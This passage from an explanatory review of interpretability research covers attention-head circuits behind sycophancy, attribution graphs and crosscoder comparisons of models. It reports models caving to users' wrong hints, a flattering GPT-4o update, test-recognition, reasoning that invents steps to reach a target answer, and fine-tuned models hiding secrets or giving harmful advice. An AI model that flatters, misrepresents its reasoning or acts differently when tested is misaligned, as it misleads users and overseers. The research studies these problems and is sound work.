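This swap changes only where heads attend, whereas KV-cache patching exchanges the keys and values they read. The researchers chose the six layers just below the lowest reader (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo). On suggested answers, the swap closed 72% or 73% of the gap in susceptibility in Tulu and 61% or 62% in OLMo, depending on the direction. Giving the DPO checkpoint the later checkpoint's attention patterns made it more susceptible, and the reverse swap made the later checkpoint less so. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct. The swap meets most of the standard set out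 at the start for explaining a difference, since it puts a named part of one model into the state it has in the other and works in both directions.

This explanation is still coarse, because six layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contain 192 heads and the swap doesn't identify which of them matter. As with patched activations, the weights responsible may also lie in earlier layers. Swapping only the queries moved 46% to 57% of the difference, more than swapping only the keys or only the values, which suggests that the last stage mainly changed what the heads search for. It remains unexplained why training that rewards verifiably correct answers should make a model easier to mislead.

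The readers are a poor explanation for the change in behaviour, even though their attention to the cued letter rises from DPO to the final stage in both pipelines. Scaling that attention to match the other checkpoint's closed 36% to 37% of the gap in behaviour between the checkpoints in OLMo, but none of it in Tulu. In Tulu, the readers' attention seems to be a symptom of the change rather than its cause.

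### Failed predictions and an awkward control

Swapping attention patterns in any layers might shift behaviour, so the experiment needed control layers. Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that the six middle layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. Tulu did not meet this threshold, because two random sets of layers moved 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the six middle layers. Both random sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer.

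The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each pipeline that avoided the middle layers and all layers with readers or writers. None of these moved as much as 30% in either direction. This shows that most of the network doesn't carry the difference, but it doesn't show that only the middle layers do. In Tulu, swapping the patterns of layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68%, and swapping them together with those of the middle layers moved 88% to 89%. Part of layer 17's effect may come from the layers below it, because its patterns depend on their outputs. The researchers also decided to exclude layer 17 after seeing its effect on the same questions.

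The paper lists 13 rules that its results did not meet. For example, the researchers expected that exchanging values would move less than 30% of the difference, but in Tulu it moved 33% to 38%. An early version of the stage comparison used cues so strong that both checkpoints followed them almost every time, so the researchers built a milder set. The researchers fixed decision rules before data collection for only four of the 13 stage tests, and they recorded all the rules in their own log, without external timestamps. The swaps involve only 57 questions in Tulu and 54 in OLMo.

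Publishing so many failures makes the study more credible. None of them undermines the basic finding that attention in the middle of the network accounts for much of the difference, but they weaken the more detailed claims about which layers and heads are responsible.

### Free-form answers and attempts to reduce caving

On open trivia questions, which are closer to most conversations than multiple-choice questions are, a user's stated belief changed 71% of Gemma 2 2B's correct answers and 25% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Patching the circuit reversed 16% of these changes in Gemma and 7% in Llama, where the best random set reversed 5%. So the multiple-choice circuit contributes at most modestly to sycophancy in free-form answers.

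The heads matter more when the user challenges an answer the model has already given. Patching them restored the original answer in 75% of such cases in Gemma 2 2B but 44% in Llama, below the 50% threshold set in advance.

Reducing a model's attention to a hint makes it cave less to wrong hints, but also makes it benefit less from correct ones. In Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the attention to the words "I think the answer is X" by 0.1 removed 75% of the caving that the hint had caused when X was wrong, and 76% of the accuracy that it had added when X was right. Both effects shrink because the intervention depends on where the hint is, not on whether it is correct.

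It would be more useful for a model to give less weight to unreliable hints, but Gemma shows little sign of doing this. It gave the hinted answer on 71% of questions when the hint began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", compared with 14% when there was no hint. Making models more confident in their original answers didn't reliably stop them from giving in. Reasoning before answering reduced how often Tulu gave in from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, where it can work out the answer again, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

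### Other studies of the same heads

Several other 2026 studies looked for the heads behind sycophancy, using methods that find different parts of the process. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. In Gemma 3, only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried a clear signal of sycophancy. A probe alone can't show whether the model uses that signal.

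Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, describe the step that selects the answer in more detail. They placed a persuasive passage before multiple-choice questions in four model families and found a few "decision heads" that copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama 3, restoring only the attention pattern of head 24 in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points, while restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47. Persuasion therefore acts on this head mainly by changing where it attends. Heads in earlier layers respond to keywords in the passage and change a one-dimensional signal on the options' tokens, which causes the decision head to attend to the wrong option.

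This head has the same number as the main writer that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. The number of the main decision head in OLMo 2 also matches, and both teams studied the same checkpoint of that model. The two accounts fit together if the writer attends to the end of an option, where Sun and colleagues changed the head's attention, instead of to its letter. In that case, a "writer" also reads which option to choose, and it is less surprising that swapping the attention patterns of layer 17 moved so much of the difference in Tulu.

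Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated the heads that carry the user's opinion from those that retrieve the answer. They compared prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion with prompts in which two options exchange letters. Both changes alter the answer's letter, but only the first involves an opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the opinion began to affect the last token at around layer 12, while answer retrieval began at layer 17. Patching four early "opinion heads" reduced sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected prompts to 13.5%.

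The opinion heads aren't induction heads. None of the ten strongest was in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying, and the same heads largely carried the opinion when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. They also seem to encode which answer the user prefers, not the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues patched an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, the probability of the original wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as it did with an answer-retrieval head.

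Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same on free-form trivia questions. Gupta and colleagues found weak free-form results, but the studies patched different sets of heads, so the findings may not conflict. The heads that detect an opinion may be general, while some of those that turn it into an option letter may matter only in multiple choice. Challenges that don't suggest another answer, such as "Are you sure?", involved mostly different heads, which may be why the circuit explained less than half of Llama's retractions.

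Chen and colleagues also found that seven of the ten opinion heads were already among the strongest in the Llama base model. On average, the ten heads had more than twice the effect in the instruct model (0.116 compared with 0.051), while the answer-retrieval heads had almost the same effect in both. This supports the view that post-training strengthens an existing mechanism. However, the base model was given plain text and the instruct model was given chat format, which may account for some of the increase. The format is unlikely to have affected all the heads equally, since the answer-retrieval heads barely changed, but it could still have affected the opinion heads in particular.

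Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied heads that respond both to false statements and to users' wrong opinions. Silencing them in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts stayed at about 70%. Unlike opinion heads, these heads evidently help the model resist a user's wrong opinion. One model may therefore give in more than another because it has a weaker error signal, a stronger response to the hint, or both.

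Pandey also compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta built from the same base weights with updated post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%. In the older model, 57 of the 72 strongest heads for sycophancy were also among the strongest for detecting false statements, compared with 51 of 72 in the newer one. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised the sycophancy rate by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. Pandey concludes that the update masked the circuit without removing it. But adding these increases to the original rates gives about 50% and 31%, so the newer model would remain less sycophantic even without this direction. The ablations show that both models still use the signal, but finding out what made the newer one more resistant would require swapping parts between them, as was done with attention in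 Tulu's checkpoints.

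## Comparing models by learned features

Attention heads are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but a single head may have several functions. MLP layers also do much of the computation, and separately trained models have no matching heads. Some researchers therefore compare models by their features instead. They train an auxiliary network to break a model's activations into these features, which are directions that ideally each represent one recognisable thing.

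### When a head is the wrong unit

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined single heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on a wide range of text. One head in an early layer has three unrelated uses. The tokeniser splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also connects the pieces of long words and attends from each line break to an earlier one. Previous work had studied only its role at line breaks, where it helps to measure the width of a line. Ablating this head to test line breaking would also disturb how the model reads years.

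The tokens alone may also not show what a head responds to. Another head tends to attend from a country to something that doesn't belong to it. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each claim five cities are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. But in ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Explaining this behaviour requires knowing what the residual stream contains at "a".

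### Breaking activations into features

Models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, using directions that overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It approximates an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active the feature is. There are many more features than dimensions, but training keeps all except a few at zero for any one token. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

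A sparse autoencoder describes an activation without showing how the model computed it. A transcoder instead reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a version in which features in one layer also help predict the outputs of all later MLP layers:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

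Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features in layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty for active features.

They then replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with these predictions. The altered model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, since the researchers had left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence.

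### Circuits between features

An attribution graph is a circuit drawn between features for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen and colleagues add the prediction errors back as separate nodes and freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation. The direct effects between features are then linear, and the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

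If $s$ has an activation of 4 and the weight from $s$ to $t$ is 0.5, $s$ adds 2 to the input of $t$. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only those that most influence the output.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin", and a more direct path also leads from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This confirms that the intermediate step matters in the real model. The attribution graph alone can't confirm this because it describes an approximation of the model.

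Models can also differ in the features they learn. Lindsey and colleagues found that features that work the same way in several languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. Such a difference might affect how well two models answer an English question in French, but the frequency of these features doesn't show that they cause any particular difference in answers.

### Why a head attends where it does

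Because the attention patterns are frozen, these graphs don't show why heads attend where they do. For example, given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to this prediction, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is less informative than the two-head explanation of induction from 2021.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, so they expressed both as sums of features and multiplied them out:

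$$x_t^T W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\; d_i^T W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{terms for constants and errors}.$$

Each term shows how much a pair of features, one at each position, raises or lowers the score. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

For "Sally", the scores came mainly from a general tendency to attend to names and a more specific tendency to attend to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the features for such names from the keys of selected heads, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This required altering 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with titles, so even the previous-token step depended on meaning here.

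Sometimes the heads matter more than the features they connect. Haiku used broadly similar features at the word "banana" when asked whether a banana is yellow and when asked whether it is red. But one group of heads carried the information when the colour was right, and another group carried it when the colour was wrong. Comparing only the active features at "banana" would have missed this difference.

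This method could extend the study of hints at wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues' swaps between checkpoints suggested that the last training stage mainly changed the heads' queries, but didn't show what had changed in them. In an invented example, a head gives the correct option a score of 3.0 in both checkpoints. The hinted option scores 0.5 in the earlier checkpoint and 2.5 in the later one, because a feature for "the user has stated an opinion" interacts more strongly with a feature for "the option the user named". If the head attends only to these two options, the hinted one's share rises from 8% to 38%. Researchers could use the decomposition to identify the pair of features responsible, then test that explanation by changing those features.

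Several methods for decomposing attention layers still take the patterns as given:

| Method | Treatment of attention patterns |
|---|---|
| Attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders | Frozen |
| Sparse autoencoders on the output of attention layers | Computed by the original model, not explained |
| Multi-token transcoders, which imitate a whole attention layer | Combined from the original model's frozen patterns |
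| Low-rank sparse attention | Learned again, in a form that is still hard to interpret |
| Kamath and colleagues' decomposition | Scores explained for one pair of positions at a time |

Even Kamath and colleagues' method doesn't automatically show which other positions competed for the attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. An attention score is high when features of the query and the key align within one of these parts.

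### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so their features correspond from the start:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the residual stream, usually at a middle layer of each.
2. Match the tokens. If one model has "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", use the last token of each version.
3. Multiply each model's activation by its own encoder matrix, and average the two results.
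4. Keep the largest values and set the rest to zero. This gives a single list of feature activations, $z$.
5. Reconstruct each model's activation from $z$ with that model's own decoder matrix.

Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

$$\lVert x^A - W_d^A z \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - W_d^B z \rVert^2.$$

Each feature therefore has one direction in A and another in B. If $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are these directions, the usual measure of how specific the feature is to A is

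$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means the feature helps reconstruct only A, a value near 0 means it helps reconstruct only B, and a value of 0.5 means it contributes equally to both.

The training objective favours shared features because only a limited number can be active at once. If a shared feature reduces the error by 1 in each of two models, a feature specific to model A has to reduce A's error by more than 2 to replace it.

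A crosscoder can also miss differences in strength that depend on the input. If the direction for "reply in French" is always twice as long in A, $R_i$ is 0.67, which reveals the difference. But if A represents the instruction more strongly only when the question is long, the feature's value in $z$ can't record this, because both models share it. Detecting the difference would require comparing the two encoders' results before step 3 averages them. Post-training often seems to strengthen or weaken existing mechanisms, so someone who looks only for features found in one model could overlook a likely explanation. A crosscoder on the residual stream also doesn't model attention, so it can't show which heads produced a feature.

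### Political and copyright features in unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models with different architectures. To counter the crosscoder's bias toward shared features, they reserved 5% of its 131,072 features for each model (about 6,550 each) and prevented those features from affecting the other model's reconstruction.

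The first pair was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One of Qwen's features was for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction to the residual stream, a technique called steering, made it produce text resembling propaganda, while subtracting the direction made its answer more truthful. More specific features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to other countries. Strengthening one of Llama's features made it assert American superiority.

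The second pair was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. One GPT-OSS feature controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model cite copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model usually invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. The researchers hadn't known about this difference beforehand, but earlier work had led them to expect the political features. They also found a CCP feature in the DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model from a Qwen3 base, so this is only partly an independent replication.

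Jiralerspong and Bricken measured the effects of the main features by steering each one at several strengths on 30 prompts and having another language model rate the answers. In the first pair, the CCP feature shifted Qwen's answers in both directions, and the American feature made Llama more nationalistic. Neither feature had much effect when translated into the other model with a separately trained linear map.

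The evidence is stronger for the CCP feature than for the American feature. Subtracting the American feature produced no interpretable change, so the tests show that this feature can cause nationalistic answers, but not that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it. Neither test measured how much of the normal difference between the two models a feature explains.

The shared part of the dictionary also offers a rough translation between residual streams that have no common axes. The researchers took a direction for sycophancy from Llama, found the shared features closest to it and combined those features' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in a similar way. This suggests a way to transfer a signal from one model to an unrelated one, although it is much less exact than exchanging activations between checkpoints.

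### Finding what narrow fine-tuning changed

Ordinary crosscoders work less well when one model is a narrowly fine-tuned version of the other. Such fine-tuning changes the activations only slightly, so ignoring the change costs little in reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term for the difference itself. With $a$ for the original model's activation and $b$ for the fine-tuned model's, it is

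$$\left\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2.$$

$W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the features not reserved for what the models share. The zero stops the shared features from accounting for the difference. To make the difference easier to see, the researchers also had each model answer ordinary prompts and then ran both models on both sets of answers.

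They tested ten models that other researchers had trained to have a known behaviour. Two had learned false facts, one hid a secret word, one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and six gave harmful advice after narrow training. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the largest relative decoder norms on the fine-tuned side and tested them by steering. They found a relevant feature in all ten models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six, and versions without such features did so in at most five.

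The result for cats was weaker than the count suggests. Steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts, and when asked about its favourite animal, the steered original model expressed affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. For harmful advice, adding the feature to the original model was more effective at producing the behaviour than subtracting it from the fine-tuned model was at stopping it, so the feature may be only part of what maintains the behaviour.

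Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched the scores of the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method in which an AI agent reads activation differences as words and then questions the model. The simpler method did better on the preference for cats.

### Could the differences come from the method?

Because the method reserves features for each model, even two identical models would each get about 6,550 features that count as specific. In tests on artificial data with known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken's version found more of the truly specific concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it generally also produced more false positives. They acknowledge that most of the model-specific features in their real comparisons don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method for screening. Their test with a separate linear map partly addresses this problem, since it doesn't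 rely on the crosscoder's own division of features, but a feature can also fail the test because the map translates it badly.

Kassem and colleagues ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All relative norms were between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This is the easiest test for this kind of error, because identical models produce identical activations. Two copies fine-tuned on the same data in a different order would be a better control.

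Retraining the same crosscoder can also change which features it finds. The broad CCP feature appeared in all three runs with different random starting weights, but the American feature and the more specific Chinese ones appeared in only two. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Finding a feature in only one model also doesn't show that the other lacks the concept. Llama may well represent the CCP's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's and has the same effect.

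Reconstruction errors further weaken negative results. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen explained about 82% of the variance in their activations, and the cause of a different answer could be in the remaining 18%. Ameisen and colleagues describe how Haiku refused a garbled request for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Researchers can steer the original model to confirm a feature they have found, but not to find one missing from the dictionary.

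Feature labels can mislead because they usually describe the texts that activate a feature, not what the feature does. One GPT-OSS feature was automatically labelled "OpenAI", but strengthening the feature made the model claim to be ChatGPT. Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them, so the label "predicts 'during'" would cover more cases than any one of those features does.

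Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of interventions, to avoid fitting the labels to the results. Jiralerspong and Bricken searched the labels for potentially concerning features and then steered those features, which also tests labels after they have been assigned. Still, both studies present selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

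### Access, scale and long reasoning

Outsiders cannot use these methods, or circuit analysis, on closed models, which are the models whose differences users are most likely to notice. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that such a comparison might have revealed the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release, though only OpenAI could have made the comparison. Developers do use these methods internally. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic compared stages of training in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model came to show signs of recognising when it was being tested.

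The crosscoder studies used open models of 1 to 20 billion parameters, well below frontier size. Although Bricken works at Anthropic, his study with Jiralerspong didn't compare any Claude models. Anthropic's *HeadVis* paper of May 2026 examined the internals of a Claude model released in October 2024, but didn't compare it with a successor.

Collecting the activations for one pair of models took three graphics processors about a day, and training the crosscoder took one processor another day, so computing power isn't the main obstacle at this size. Labelling the features required about 500,000 queries to a large language model. Each new pair needs its own crosscoder, and the ones trained here covered only one layer per model.

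Reasoning models add a different problem because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. An attribution graph covers one output token, and Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph when the method works. At one hour per graph, analysing 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take about a year of full-time work. Many tokens won't need a graph, but someone has to decide which ones matter. The graphs also grow with the length of the text, and Luger and colleagues note that heads that attend over long distances have been studied less than other heads.

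Reading a model's written reasoning cannot replace tracing its internal computation. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku worked backwards from a target answer to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it.

Comparing two reasoning models is even harder, because after the first different token, positions in their texts no longer correspond. One could run model B on the reasoning that model A wrote and compare the two models' features at each token. This would show how they process the same steps, but not why B would have generated different ones. To study that, one would have to look at the tokens where B's own reasoning first differs from A's.
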